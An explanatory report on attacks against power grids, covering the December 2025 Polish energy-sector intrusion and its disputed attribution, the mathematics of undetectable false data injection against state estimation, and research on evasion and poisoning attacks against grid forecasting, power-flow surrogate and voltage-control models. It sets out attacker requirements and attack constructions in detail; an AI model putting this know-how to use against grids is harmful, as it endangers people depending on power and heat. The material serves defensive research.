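The hackers tried to run a wiper, malware that destroys files, across the plant's computers, but ESET's security software blocked it. ESET found that the hackers responded by changing the wiper twice and trying again. They built the last two versions 53 minutes apart, and all three versions probably failed.

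A smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, fared worse. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) first disclosed the attack in August 2026. The hackers reached the plant from a wind farm, and the only link between the two was a private mobile-data network that a distribution company ran to communicate with its sites. The network let any device contact any other, and the plant's device had a factory password. The industry generally treats such networks as safe because they are separate from the internet.

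The distribution company required the farms to communicate with it through a restricted type of link, which protected its own systems, and the wind farm complied. But the company had set no rules for the settings page of the farm's mobile router, and the hackers used the router to get onto the network. CERT Polska found the same weakness at other Polish companies and believes it is widespread abroad.

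After exploring the plant for over a week, the hackers stopped its industrial controllers on the morning of 29 December and locked staff out with new passwords. The steam turbine and the water treatment system shut down. While the hackers were still in the network, staff began resetting the controllers and reloading their programs from backups. The plant was out of action only briefly, and no customer lost heat or electricity.

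Contractors were doing maintenance at the time, so the staff mistook the attack for a contractor's error and reported the shutdown only for information. CERT Polska investigated because it knew about the other attacks that day. It needed more than three months to work out what had happened, partly because the reset that got the plant running again had also deleted the controllers' logs. The investigators succeeded only because one router ran older software that kept its logs through a reset, according to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*.

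Prime Minister Donald Tusk said the system was never at risk, while a senior minister said the country had come "very close" to a blackout. The British government later said that 500,000 people could have lost electricity. That figure may come from the large plant's heating customers, since CERT Polska mentions only heat when it discusses them. CERT Polska's technical findings fit Tusk's account of the grid better than the minister's, but a long heating failure in that weather could have killed people.

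### The dispute over who attacked Poland

CERT Polska and two security firms agree that the hackers were probably linked to the Russian state, but not on which agency they worked for. CERT Polska traced the hacked servers and routers through which the attackers connected, and found that they largely matched those used by a group that security firms call Static Tundra or Berserk Bear. The FBI has linked this group to Centre 16 of Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB).

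ESET studied the wiper and attributes it with medium confidence to Sandworm, the GRU group. The wiper resembled one Sandworm had used in Ukraine, and the hackers spread it by a method Sandworm often uses. CERT Polska had also noticed the similarity but found it too general to identify anyone. Dragos, which helped respond to the attack, attributes it with moderate confidence to a group it calls Electrum, which overlaps with Sandworm.

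These findings may be compatible. ESET had no evidence of how the hackers first got in, and says another group may have prepared the attack and then handed over to Sandworm. It saw a similar handover in Ukraine in 2025. CERT Polska says it cannot determine whether Sandworm took part. Both kinds of evidence can also mislead, since groups can share hacked servers and copy each other's techniques.

On 13 July 2026, Britain and the EU blamed Centre 16. *Exposing Russia's malicious cyber ecosystem* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), describes this as a coordinated attribution. It followed CERT Polska's challenge to the two firms, according to The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack as UK and EU*. The governments' announcements gave no technical evidence. Their verdict adds weight to CERT Polska's view because they may have had secret intelligence, but outsiders cannot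 check it, and it does not rule out a second group. Russia denies carrying out such attacks.

Who carried out the attack affects which intruders a grid operator should worry about. Sandworm has a ten-year record of sabotage. The FSB group was known for its interest in energy companies, but CERT Polska says no one had publicly linked it to a destructive attack before. If CERT Polska is right, hackers who have only spied on a grid for years can turn to sabotage.

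### Intrusions that have not caused outages

In August 2026, US authorities disrupted a years-long, China-backed operation in which hackers took over internet-connected devices and used them to target important industries and federal agencies. *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure* (Jones, 2026) reports from court records that the targets included power companies and the Department of Energy. Being targeted does not mean that a company lost control of anything, and the hackers may only have wanted to steal information. But spying and sabotage both require access, so defenders who find an intruder early often cannot tell which one the intruder intends.

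The Iran-linked group CyberAv3ngers appears to have more openly destructive aims. Experts blame it for earlier attacks on American water utilities. *U.S. energy utilities in crosshairs of Iran-linked hackers* (Geller, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the security company Palo Alto Networks said the group had begun a new campaign against the energy sector and was becoming bolder and more destructive. This warning does not show that the group has caused an outage.

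### Passwords, manual control and AI

The hackers in Ukraine in 2015 and in Poland ten years later relied on remote access and passwords, and they targeted the equipment that control room staff use to monitor and control the grid. The main change was the point of attack, which moved from the control systems of distribution companies to sites at the edge of the network. These sites are numerous, unstaffed and often poorly protected. Automatic control by AI is also closest to routine use there.

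Manual operation helped a great deal in 2015, because staff could close breakers without the computers. In Poland, the damage was limited because the farms could generate without outside instructions and the smaller heat plant had backup copies of its control programs. Manual operation would not work for a million home batteries, because crews could not visit them all as they can with 30 substations. After years of using an AI dispatch system, a utility may also have few staff who have ever dispatched the grid without it.

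In the Polish attacks, the hackers were the ones using AI. At a manufacturing company attacked the same day, they used a wiper that a language model had probably written in large part. It overwrote only pieces of each file, apparently to save time, but CERT Polska found that this took longer than overwriting the whole file.

CERT Polska's account describes damage to site controllers and communications, but no tampering with decisions about how much each farm produces. Dragos' less detailed summary of its intelligence brief, *ELECTRUM*, refers to attacks on "renewable energy dispatch systems", which could suggest that the hackers had interfered with the software that makes those decisions.

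Hackers may have left AI models alone because few grids gave a model direct control over equipment, and someone who can already open a breaker gains little by deceiving a model that only gives advice. Both reasons will weaken as utilities automate more. Deceiving a model would also suit an attacker who wanted to stay hidden, and such attacks are the least likely to appear in incident reports.

### What incident reports leave out

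Companies seldom publish more about an attack than they have to, and governments choose what to reveal and when. On 15 January 2026, the Polish government's *Poland Stops Cyberattacks on Energy Infrastructure* (2026) stated that there had been no blackout "or other negative consequences". Two weeks later CERT Polska described wrecked controllers at wind and solar farms across the country, and in August it also reported the stopped turbine. Security firms often know more than they publish, and they have products to sell. ESET reported that its own software blocked the wiper, and its account is more credible because CERT Polska independently reported that security software stopped the attack.

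The published cases are also a small and unusual selection. Holyrood's *UK sanctions destructive Russian cyber hackers targeting critical services* (2026) reports that the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it had dealt with more than 200 incidents related to critical infrastructure in the year to May 2026. About three quarters were probably the work of hostile states. But detailed public reports exist for only a handful of attacks on grids, mostly ones that caused an outage or obvious damage. These reports show what attackers can do, but not how often they try or succeed.

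They are even weaker evidence about AI, because a utility could easily mistake an altered forecast for an ordinary error, much as staff at the smaller Polish plant blamed a stopped turbine on a contractor's mistake. If engineers then retrained the model or restored an old copy, they could overwrite the evidence, as the plant's staff did when they reset their controllers.

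## How false measurements can mislead dispatch

A hacker who alters a grid's measurements can make the control centre itself send out the wrong set-points. Bad-data detection catches many wrong readings, but an attacker who knows the network can choose false readings that pass it. The published investigations in Ukraine and Poland do not describe this kind of attack, called false data injection, so the evidence for it comes from mathematics and simulated grids.

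### The residual test

State estimation starts from a model of the network as a set of buses, the points where lines, plants and customers connect. The voltage at some buses rises and falls slightly later than at others, and the voltage angle measures this lag. Power flows towards the bus that lags. In the DC model, a linear simplification, the flow on a line equals the difference in angle between its two ends divided by the line's reactance (its opposition to alternating current).

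If x is the list of n unknown angles and z is the list of m meter readings, the model is

z = Hx + e

Here e stands for the meters' errors, and H is a matrix, or table of numbers, that depends on which buses the lines connect and on their reactances. Grids have more meters than unknowns, so no set of angles fits every reading exactly. The weighted least-squares estimate is the set that fits best, with accurate meters counting for more:

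x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

W contains one weight per meter, equal to 1 divided by the variance of that meter's usual error.

The residual, z − Hx̂, is the gap between the actual readings and the readings that the estimate implies. Bad-data detection squares each meter's gap, multiplies it by the meter's weight, adds up the results and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold. When errors are random and normally distributed, the total follows a chi-squared distribution with m − n degrees of freedom, so engineers can set the threshold for a chosen false-alarm rate, such as 5%.

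### A three-bus example

Suppose identical lines with a reactance of 1 join three buses, and one unit of power is 100 MW. Buses 1 and 2 have plants and customers. Bus 3 is a city that needs 1.5 units more than its own plant generates, and this shortfall is its load on the network. If x₂ and x₃ are the angles by which buses 2 and 3 lag behind bus 1, the flows are:

- x₂ from bus 1 to bus 2;
- x₃ from bus 1 to bus 3;
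- x₃ − x₂ from bus 2 to bus 3.

The direct flow from 1 to 3 must therefore equal the sum of the other two. The table compares the true flows with two sets of wrong readings.

| Readings | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3 | 2 to 3 | Apparent load at bus 3 | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | No |
| One meter off by 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 1.8 | Yes |
| Both flows into bus 3 raised by 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 2.1 | No |

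With one faulty meter, the measured direct flow is 1.3, but the other two measured flows add up to 1.0. Least squares spreads the mismatch evenly and estimates flows of 0.6, 1.2 and 0.6, each 0.1 away from its reading. If the meters' usual error is 0.02, the test total is 3 × (0.1 / 0.02)² = 75, far above the 5% threshold of 3.84. The operators know that something is wrong but cannot tell which meter is faulty, because all three readings differ from their estimates by the same amount. Real grids have more meters per unknown, which usually makes a single bad one easier to find.

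The readings in the last row are just as wrong, but they agree with each other exactly because 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3. The control centre would conclude that the city needs 2.1 units.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that this works on any grid under the linear model. They first published the result in 2009. Suppose an attacker adds a list of errors a = Hc to the readings, where c is any change in the angles. The new estimate is

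(HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + c

and the new residual is

z + Hc − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The residual is the same as before the attack, so the test gives the same result however large c is. In the example, c is (0, 0.3), a false extra lag of 0.3 at bus 3, and Hc is (0, 0.3, 0.3).

In the false picture, the extra power reaching bus 3 comes from buses 1 and 2, which each send out 0.3 more. Control centres usually know what their plants are producing, so the estimate will show customers using 0.3 less at each of those two buses. If the control centre also meters the total power entering or leaving each bus, the attacker must alter those three readings to match.

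Researchers call this load redistribution because the false readings shift load between buses while keeping the total the same. *Joint Sensor Deployment and Physics-Informed Graph Transformer for Smart Grid Attack Detection* (2026) measures how noticeable such an attack is by the largest percentage change in any one load. The city's load appears to jump by 40%, which an operator comparing it with the forecast would probably notice. A gradual change would be harder to spot, especially if the forecasting model kept retraining on the false readings.

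### From a false load to a wrong dispatch

Suppose the direct line can carry 1.0, so it is already at its limit. The plant at bus 1 generates at $20 per megawatt-hour and the city's plant at $50. The false readings make the direct line appear to be 0.3 over its limit. To remove this apparent overload, optimal power flow moves 45 MW of generation from bus 1 to the city, since two thirds of any power sent from bus 1 to bus 3 takes the direct line. This costs an extra $1,350 an hour and leaves the line under-used.

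The attacker could also subtract 0.3 from both flows into the city. The direct line would then appear to be 0.3 below its limit, and the program would move 45 MW of generation from the city's plant (if it is running) to the cheaper plant. The line's true flow would rise to 1.3, or 30% above the limit, while the control room's screens showed 1.0.

The dispatch calculation is correct in both cases, but its inputs are false. Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems*, describe the same two outcomes for real networks. Imaginary congestion raises costs and prices, and underestimated flows can overload lines and, in severe conditions, start cascading failures. They add that errors from worn-out sensors reach the dispatch calculation in the same way. A surrogate model that replaced optimal power flow would receive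 the same false loads and could also have weaknesses of its own.

### Random errors and chosen errors

In theory, faults and attacks differ mainly in coordination. Broken sensors produce errors independently of each other, while an attacker chooses a combination of errors that the test cannot detect.

Any set of measurement errors has one part that changes the residual and another that changes only the estimate. If the errors are independent and similar in size, the first part averages (m − n)/m of the total squared error, where m is the number of meters and n is the number of estimated values. The share is a third in the three-bus grid, where the faulty meter's squared error was 0.09 and the squared gaps added up to 0.03. It is 73% in the largest grid that Liu and colleagues tested, which has 300 buses and 1,122 meters. Large random faults are therefore very likely to set off an alarm, but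 a well-designed attack leaves the residual unchanged.

Accidental faults can also produce coordinated errors. If a software error in a common type of meter inflated every reading by 10%, the readings would still be consistent with one another, because the error would equal Hc with c = 0.1x. The residual test would miss this common-cause failure just as it misses an attack, although comparing the readings with data from other kinds of equipment could reveal it.

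Hurricanes also cause correlated failures, but the resulting false readings, unlike an attacker's, are unlikely to agree with each other. Missing readings are a bigger problem for the test. If a storm knocks out one of the three meters in the example, two readings remain for two unknowns. Any two readings then fit perfectly, so the test can no longer detect errors.

### How much protection the N-1 criterion gives

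False measurements can distort the results of the study that checks whether the grid meets the N-1 criterion, which engineers did not design with such measurements in mind. But the spare capacity that N-1 requires makes overloads harder to cause.

The dispatch example ignored the N-1 criterion. If each line can carry 1.0, the criterion limits the city's imports to 1.0, because all of them would have to arrive through bus 2 if the direct line failed. At that limit, the direct line normally carries only 0.67. An attacker who subtracts 0.1 from both measured flows into the city makes imports look like 0.8, so the dispatch program raises them by 0.2. True imports are now 1.2, and the direct line carries 0.8. No line is overloaded, but if the direct line fails, the line from bus 2 will have to carry 20% more than its limit.

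Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *N-1 Reliability Makes It Difficult for False Data Injection Attacks*, found the same pattern on an invented but realistic model of the Texas grid with 2,000 buses. They simulated the control centre's full sequence of state estimation, N-1 study and dispatch. Attacks designed for a simpler dispatch calculation without N-1 had no effect. In one case the attacker expected to overload a transformer running at 77% of its limit, but the real dispatch did not change because that transformer was not restricting it.

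Chu and colleagues then assumed the attacker knew everything about the control centre's software, including its reserve rules and line ratings. They targeted the 25 cases in which the failure of another component would bring a line close to its emergency limit. In 8 of these cases, the attack pushed the line over that limit once the component failed, mostly by less than 10%. No attack they tried caused an overload without a component failure, even when false data could change the apparent loads by up to 90%. One typical attack required control of the meters at more than 800 buses.

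Chu and colleagues conclude that physical damage is extremely hard to cause this way. They point out that an attacker able to knock out lines at will has little need for false data, and that an overloaded line takes time to heat up, which gives operators a chance to act.

These are good reasons to doubt the most alarming accounts of false data injection, but the result comes from one grid with plenty of spare capacity, where no line carried more than 90% of its limit in normal operation. The program that searched for attacks also did not always find the strongest one. The time a line takes to heat up helps only if operators know about the overload, which the false readings may conceal. A grid that has lost its N-1 protection without anyone noticing is also more vulnerable to the next storm or equipment failure, which the attacker does not have to cause.

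### What the attacker needs

The basic attack requires knowing H. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this information is hard to get, since it is normally available only in control centres and changes whenever a line goes out for maintenance. Later research found that an attacker can succeed with less information. *From Cycle Space to Cycle Manifold* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) proved that the undetectable errors in the linear model are exactly those that keep the flows consistent around every loop of the network, as in the three-bus example. To find all of these errors, an attacker needs to know which lines form the loops and how the reactances within connected loops compare, but nothing about lines outside any loop.

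Li and colleagues also showed how to estimate this from past measurements alone. On a 118-bus test grid with 186 lines, their method needed only 186 snapshots of the flows. The learned rules were more than 99% accurate when measurement noise was below about 6%, and about 91% accurate when noise was 10%. These figures don't measure how often an attack succeeds. The method also assumes that the attacker has readings from every line, so the attacker needs a lot of access to make up for missing knowledge.

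Grid companies release artificial datasets for research, with the true loads disguised. *Synthesizing Grid Data with Cyber Resilience and Privacy Guarantees* (2025) warns that attackers could also use these datasets to calibrate a load redistribution attack.

The number of meters an attacker must alter depends on the attacker's goal and on whether the attacker can choose which meters to alter. In Liu and colleagues' tests, an attacker with a random 30% of the meters could construct some undetectable attack about 60% of the time in a 300-bus grid and 10% of the time in a 118-bus grid. An attacker free to choose needed only four meters in every test grid, probably because a bus at the end of a single line affects few readings. Falsifying one particular angle typically took about ten meters, and falsifying ten angles at once took 55 to 140. Chu and colleagues' attacks needed far more meters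 because they had to overload a line as well as change the estimate.

An intruder inside the control centre may not need to alter meters one by one. Zaboli and Hong (2025) point out in *Generative AI for Cybersecurity of Energy Management Systems* that the residual test checks the data at only one point in the process. An attacker could change the results afterwards, in the database or on the operators' screens, without having to pass the test. The hackers in Ukraine in 2015 had reached the SCADA systems, so this kind of access is realistic.

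The last assumption is that the grid is linear. Real flows depend on voltage as well as angle, and the equations are curved. In this full AC model, the readings are z = h(x) + e, where h is a nonlinear function, and the undetectable error becomes

a = h(x̂ + c) − h(x̂)

Zografopoulos and colleagues show that this error also leaves the residual unchanged. But the attacker must now know the grid's current state as well as its structure, because the same c requires different false readings at different times of day.

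The attacker can simplify the task by working in a limited area. *Analyzing the Impact of AC False Data Injection Attacks* (2025) describes how to surround the target with buses where plants or customers connect, and make their apparent output or demand absorb every false change so that nothing outside the area looks different. Finding the most damaging attack is still a hard nonlinear problem, according to *Leveraging Convex Relaxation to Identify the Feasibility* (2025). Li and colleagues could learn the AC rules from measurements if they already knew the network's layout. Whether an attacker can learn them without the layout is an open question.

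### Protecting meters and changing the network

The theory also shows how many meters a utility must secure. If the attacker cannot alter the readings for the flows from bus 1 to buses 2 and 3, they cannot shift either angle estimate, so no undetectable attack exists. In general, complete protection under the linear model requires n secure meters whose readings alone determine the state. With fewer than n, some nonzero c always leaves the secure readings unchanged. For the 300-bus grid, this means securing about 300 of its 1,122 meters.

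Utilities could start with the most vulnerable lines. Chu and colleagues suggest encrypting measurements around these lines or setting their limits lower than necessary. Phasor measurement units can provide an independent check, but they rely on satellite time signals. Lakshminarayana, Chen and colleagues note in *Survey of Moving Target Defense in Power Grids* (2024) that attackers can fake these signals.

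Their survey also covers deliberately changing the network so that the attacker's knowledge of H becomes outdated. Devices clamped onto transmission lines can adjust the lines' reactance. Suppose the operator raises the reactance of the direct line in the example by 20%. Readings now fit only if 1.2 times the direct flow equals the sum of the other two flows. Adding 0.3 to both flows into the city leaves a mismatch of 0.06. With the same meter errors and threshold as before, the test would catch this attack about 37% of the time.

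Other attacks would still get through. An attacker could add 0.3 to the measured flow from 1 to 2 and subtract 0.3 from the measured flow from 2 to 3, creating a false load at bus 2 without affecting the direct line. Raising all three reactances by 20% would not help, because Li and colleagues showed that only relative reactances matter. Lakshminarayana and colleagues say that defending against every attack is usually impractical, so designers try to make detection as likely as possible.

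Changing the network costs money because it moves the grid away from its cheapest operating point. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Moving-Target Defense in Power Grids* (2018) compares this cost to an insurance premium; whether it is worth paying depends on how likely an attack is. In *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion*, Xiao and Weng (2026) trained a generative model to generate good settings. On a 118-bus grid with devices on a fifth of the lines, the residual test then caught 98.5% of attacks at an extra cost of $1,700 an hour, or about $15 million a year if the defence ran constantly. With settings from an older optimisation method, the test caught 95.7% at $5,300 an hour.

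These detection rates are probably too optimistic for subtle attacks. The simulated attacks shifted the estimated voltages and angles by at least a tenth of their normal range, and the devices could change a line's reactance by up to half. Xiao and Weng also tested an attacker who keeps learning from new grid measurements, and detection fell as this attacker collected more data. It fell fastest with the older method, which tends to choose similar settings under similar conditions, and more slowly when the operator picked at random from several good settings.

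## What experiments on grid AI models found

Conventional dispatch software gives the right answer for the data it receives, so an attacker has to falsify the data enough to change the right answer. A learned model can also give a badly wrong answer when the data is almost correct. Researchers have provoked such errors in models that forecast demand, approximate power flow and control voltage. Their experiments used simulated grids, mostly small ones, and often assumed that the attacker knew everything about the model. They found that the size of a model's error was a poor guide to the harm it would do.

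### Evasion and poisoning

An evasion attack alters the live inputs of a trained model, and a poisoning attack alters the data a model trains on. *Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on Feasibility and Optimality* (Agah, Li and Mohammadi, 2025) points out that an evasion attack spoils a single output, whereas a poisoned model stays wrong until someone retrains it. Researchers have studied poisoning less, partly because they assume that utilities guard training data better than live data.

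Evasion works because chosen errors add up. Suppose a forecast is a weighted sum of n inputs, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, and an attacker can change each input by at most ε. Raising every input with a positive weight and lowering every input with a negative one moves the forecast by

ε × (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|)

Random errors in the inputs mostly cancel out, while an attacker can choose errors of the same size that add up. If all the weights are equally large, the chosen errors move the forecast √n times as far as random ones typically do, or about 17 times as far for 288 inputs. A model can therefore forecast accurately despite noisy sensors and still be easy to attack.

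A neural network is not a weighted sum, but it behaves much like one when its inputs change only slightly. Its gradient, g, measures how strongly each input affects the error at that point. The simplest attack takes one step:

x̃ = x + ε × sign(g)

A stronger version takes several smaller steps, recalculates the gradient after each one and pulls back any input that has moved more than ε from its true value.

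Calculating the gradient directly requires the model's weights, so researchers call this a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't know the weights but can submit inputs and see the outputs. The attacker can estimate each input's effect on the output by raising it slightly and then lowering it slightly, which takes two queries per input.

### Forecasts of demand and prices

Research on attacking grid forecasts goes back to 2018, when Chen and colleagues misled models that forecast the electricity use of buildings. More recent studies also examine how such attacks affect the decisions that depend on the forecast.

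Chao, Ma and Zhang (2025), in *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration*, simulated a utility restoring power after a blackout. Their test network was a standard 123-bus model of a local distribution grid, split into four islands that each ran on local generators and batteries. The utility reconnected customers in stages, following a plan based on forecast demand. Two neural networks forecast demand from the previous 72 hours of load and weather data.

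The attacker altered only the weather data, because utilities often buy it from outside suppliers and receive it over external links. Each forecast used 288 weather values, four for each hour. The black-box attack found the most influential values and changed only those. Changing ten of them raised the forecasting error 2.4 times as much as a standard attack did for one network, and 3.4 times as much for the other.

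Changing four weather values made the plan for one island fail at the second stage, leaving 81% of its load without power. Changing six values for a second island and eight for a third made their plans fail at the third stage, leaving 22% and 1% of their load without power, respectively. The remaining island recovered fully because its generators had enough spare capacity.

The attack on the worst-hit island needed a forecasting error of only 0.8%, with a manipulated forecast of 2,822 kilowatts against actual demand of 2,844. Chao and colleagues assumed that the forecast would otherwise have been accurate, but real forecasts are often wrong by more than that, especially just after a blackout, when refrigerators and air conditioners all start at once. A plan with so little margin would often fail even without an attack. The experiment is therefore better evidence for keeping more generation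 in reserve during restoration, as the researchers recommend, than for the danger of this attack.

The attacker also needs to query the model many times, because estimating the gradient once takes 576 queries and the attack repeats this at every step. Sending that many queries would be easy on a poorly protected cloud service, but much harder if only the utility's own staff can use the forecasting tool.

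A forecast can also be badly wrong without doing much damage. In *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, Kortmann and Cramer (2026) carried out a white-box attack on a neural network that forecasts the next day's German electricity prices. Factories can use such forecasts to shift production to cheap hours. The network's inputs were the previous day's prices and forecasts of demand, wind and solar power.

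The attack tried to turn the day's price pattern upside down. If m is the average forecast price for the day and p is the forecast for a certain hour, the attack pushed the forecast for that hour towards

m − 3(p − m)

For example, if the average price was €80, an hour forecast at €100 would get a target of €20, which would give the factory an incentive to produce when power was expensive. The researchers removed changes that would have revealed the attack, such as adding solar power at night.

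When the changes were too small for a person to notice easily, factories still kept about 90% of the savings from flexible production. A factory's schedule depends mainly on which hours are cheapest, so an error that raised every price equally would not affect it. Kortmann and Cramer found that the direction of the changes mattered as well as their size, and concluded that future attacks should take the production schedule into account. Such attacks could leave factories with a smaller share of the savings.

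Attackers could also target the weather forecasts that grid companies use. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (2025) describes an attack on GenCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind. Falsified observations changed its forecasts of extreme weather while leaving the overall statistics of the input almost the same. If several grid companies used the same forecast, one attack could mislead all of them, and none could prevent it alone.

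An attacker can poison a demand forecast simply by inflating the past loads used to train the model. *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ₀ Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025) describes how a standard regression model trained on such data overestimates demand. For example, if an attacker raised a random third of past loads by 15%, the model's forecasts would be about 5% too high. The utility would then pay for generation it didn't need. Lowering past loads would be more dangerous, because it could leave the grid short of power. But utilities can compare each forecast with actual demand soon afterwards, so a constant 5% error would be hard to miss unless the attacker also falsified the new meter readings.

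### Surrogates for power flow

A power flow calculation works out a grid's voltages and flows from the loads and the plants' settings. Parker (2026), in *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model*, looked for settings at which a machine-learning model that approximates this calculation gives wrong results. The model, CANOS-PF, is a graph neural network, which passes information between connected buses. It had about 7.5 million weights and was trained on 48,600 solved cases for a 14-bus test grid.

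The attack was a white-box one that treated the search as an optimisation problem. Let NN(x) be the voltage that the neural network predicts at a chosen bus for the settings x, and PF(x) the voltage that the physical equations give. Engineers express voltages "per unit", as a fraction of the nominal value, and the lowest permitted voltage on this grid is 0.94. Starting from an ordinary training case x₀, the program looked for the smallest total change in settings that met two conditions:

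minimise |x₁ − x₀₁| + … + |xₙ − x₀ₙ|

subject to NN(x) ≥ 0.94 and PF(x) ≤ 0.90

The search was for cases where the surrogate model predicts an acceptable voltage but the true voltage is well below the limit. It found one in 64 of 90 attempts, usually by changing only one or two settings. In the easiest case, it changed the voltage setting at a single bus by 0.04, to 0.97.

Parker also searched for the largest errors, without trying to keep the changes small. The errors reached 0.08 per unit for voltage and 3.7 per unit for reactive power, or 370 megavolt-amperes on the usual scale for this test grid. Across all the cases from both searches, the mean squared error was more than 2,000 times the error on the training data.

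The attack found real settings at which the surrogate is wrong, without using false measurements, so the same errors could occur without an attacker. A program using the surrogate to find the cheapest dispatch would try many settings, and it might choose one because the surrogate wrongly predicted it was safe. Many of the cases the surrogate got wrong had voltages close to the lower limit, and Parker suggests adding more such cases to the training data.

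An attack search gives only a lower bound on the worst error, because it may miss larger errors. Parker's solver looked only for the best solution near its starting point. The search also held customer loads fixed, and letting them vary would probably reveal larger errors. The 26 failed attempts therefore don't prove that the surrogate is safe in those cases.

Agah and colleagues poisoned surrogates for optimal power flow instead. They used a 200-bus test grid and the linear DC model. The attacker knew the training data and roughly how the surrogates worked, and altered the loads in that data to make the surrogates schedule too much generation. The researchers compared three designs:

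| Design | Cost error before | Cost error after | Distance from a permitted dispatch before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalises violations during training | 11% | 220% | 0.06 | 30 |
| Corrects its answer in small steps (DC3) | 1.7% | 277% | 0.10 | 33 |
| Converts every answer into a permitted one (LOOP-LC) | 3.8% | 11% | 0 | 0 |

The first two designs became useless. The third still stayed within every limit, but its cost error almost tripled. However, the attack was unrealistically strong. It could change each load by up to 75%, a figure the researchers chose because they thought operators would notice a load that had doubled or fallen to zero. A routine comparison with metered loads would probably reveal much smaller changes. Each surrogate also had only 200 examples. Engineers who tested the first two designs on clean data before using them would have seen the problem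 immediately.

The difference between the designs is more convincing than the size of the errors. The third design's structure keeps it within the limits even after poisoning. This protection covers only the limits in the linear model, which ignores voltage, and it depends on the design receiving correct load values.

### Learned voltage control

Some experimental controllers use reinforcement learning to keep local voltages within limits. They estimate how good each available action would be in the long term, then take the one with the highest estimate. An attacker who alters the voltage readings can cause a bad action to get the highest estimate.

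*Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026) compares two attacks of this kind on a 123-bus distribution network. One worked in a single step and pushed more than 92% of the readings it altered to the maximum permitted change. The other took several smaller steps. The one-step attack lowered the controller's average reward more, but the stepwise attack caused far more voltage violations, with changes less than half as large. Judging the attacks by average reward, the usual measure of success in reinforcement learning, would therefore wrongly suggest that the one-step attack was more dangerous.

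How small a change must be to count as realistic is open to dispute. *QSTAformer* (2025) describes tests of a model that predicts whether voltage will recover after a disturbance. The attacks change readings from phasor measurement units by 0.01, 0.03 or 0.05 per unit, which the paper describes as within the normal error range of such sensors. However, the industry standard limits these sensors' total error to 1% in steady conditions, so only the smallest change would pass as ordinary noise.

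Other researchers test controllers against an opponent that damages the grid itself. Grid2Op, a simulator from the French transmission operator RTE, lets a learned controller reroute power and respond to failures over long periods. According to *RL2Grid* (2025), the simulations include maintenance, sudden disconnections and overloads from extreme weather, and limit how fast plants can change output and how soon a line can be reconnected. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that controllers trained on a 14-bus grid in this simulator struggled when an opponent was added. These tests resemble a storm or physical sabotage more than evasion, because the controller still receives correct data about the damaged grid.

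### Proving a limit on the error

Formal verification proves that a model's error cannot exceed a certain value for any input in a given range, whereas an attack search looks for specific inputs that cause large errors. The true worst error in that range lies between the largest error found and the smallest limit proved.

For example, suppose a very small network takes an input x from −1 to 1 and calculates a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x), and its error is a + b. An attack search that tries x = 0.5 finds an error of 0.5, so the worst error is at least 0.5. Since a and b can each be as large as 1, the worst error is at most 2. Both bounds are correct, but the true worst error is 1, because a and b are never positive at the same time.

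A better proof takes into account that a and b depend on the same input. Over the whole range, a is never more than (1 + x)/2 and b is never more than (1 − x)/2. These limits add up to 1, whatever x is. Modern verifiers compute similar straight-line limits for every unit in a network and combine them layer by layer. If the result is still too loose, they divide the problem into smaller cases and prove a tighter limit for each, which can take a very long time.

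Su and Zhao (2024), in *Neural Network Certification Informed Power System Transient Stability Preventive Control*, used both an attack search and a verifier to test a neural network that predicts whether generators will stay in step after a fault. The network was right 99.15% of the time on a 500-bus model of the South Carolina grid. They took 1,000 operating situations and let every load and plant output vary by up to 5%. In 63.4% of the situations, the attack search found a change that reversed the prediction. In another 36.2%, the verifier proved that no such change existed, and the remaining 0.4% were undecided.

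The 63.4% is not an error rate, because a stable grid may really become unstable if every load and plant output can shift by 5%, and the model would then be right to change its prediction. A grid operator would still want to know that the grid was so close to instability.

Su and Zhao then looked for a dispatch that the model would still classify as stable if renewable output varied by up to 20%, other plants by 8% and loads by 10%. They found one that cost only $22 more than the original $19,036, mainly by moving 25.5 MW of generation from one plant to another. The proof shows only that the model's prediction will stay the same within those ranges, so the grid could still be unstable if the prediction is wrong.

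### Training against the worst case

In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) used verification both to train better surrogates and to test them. Ordinary training penalises a network when its outputs for the training examples exceed the grid's limits. Giraud and colleagues added a penalty based on the proven worst case over all permitted inputs, which they recalculated during training with a fast but rough verifier. They began with ordinary training, then added penalties for voltages and line currents, and finally for plant output. They checked the finished networks with a slower, more exact verifier.

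Researchers tested two AI model designs on grids of 57 to 793 buses, with every load between 60% and 100% of its nominal value. One design predicts plant settings and then runs a conventional power flow calculation to find the rest of the grid's state. The other predicts the voltage at every bus and derives all other quantities from those voltages.

For the first design, the new training reduced the proven worst violation of plant output limits by between 45% and 89%, depending on the grid. (The paper's text gives a minimum of 55%, but its own table works out at about 45%.) The reductions for the second design look far more impressive. The table gives the worst violation of a plant's output limits, in units of 100 MW:

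| Test grid | Ordinary training: worst found | Ordinary training: proven limit | New training: worst found | New training: proven limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 0.10 | 69 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| 118 buses | 1.21 | 71 | 1.48 | 2.32 |
| 300 buses | 3.80 | 172 | 3.70 | 17.2 |
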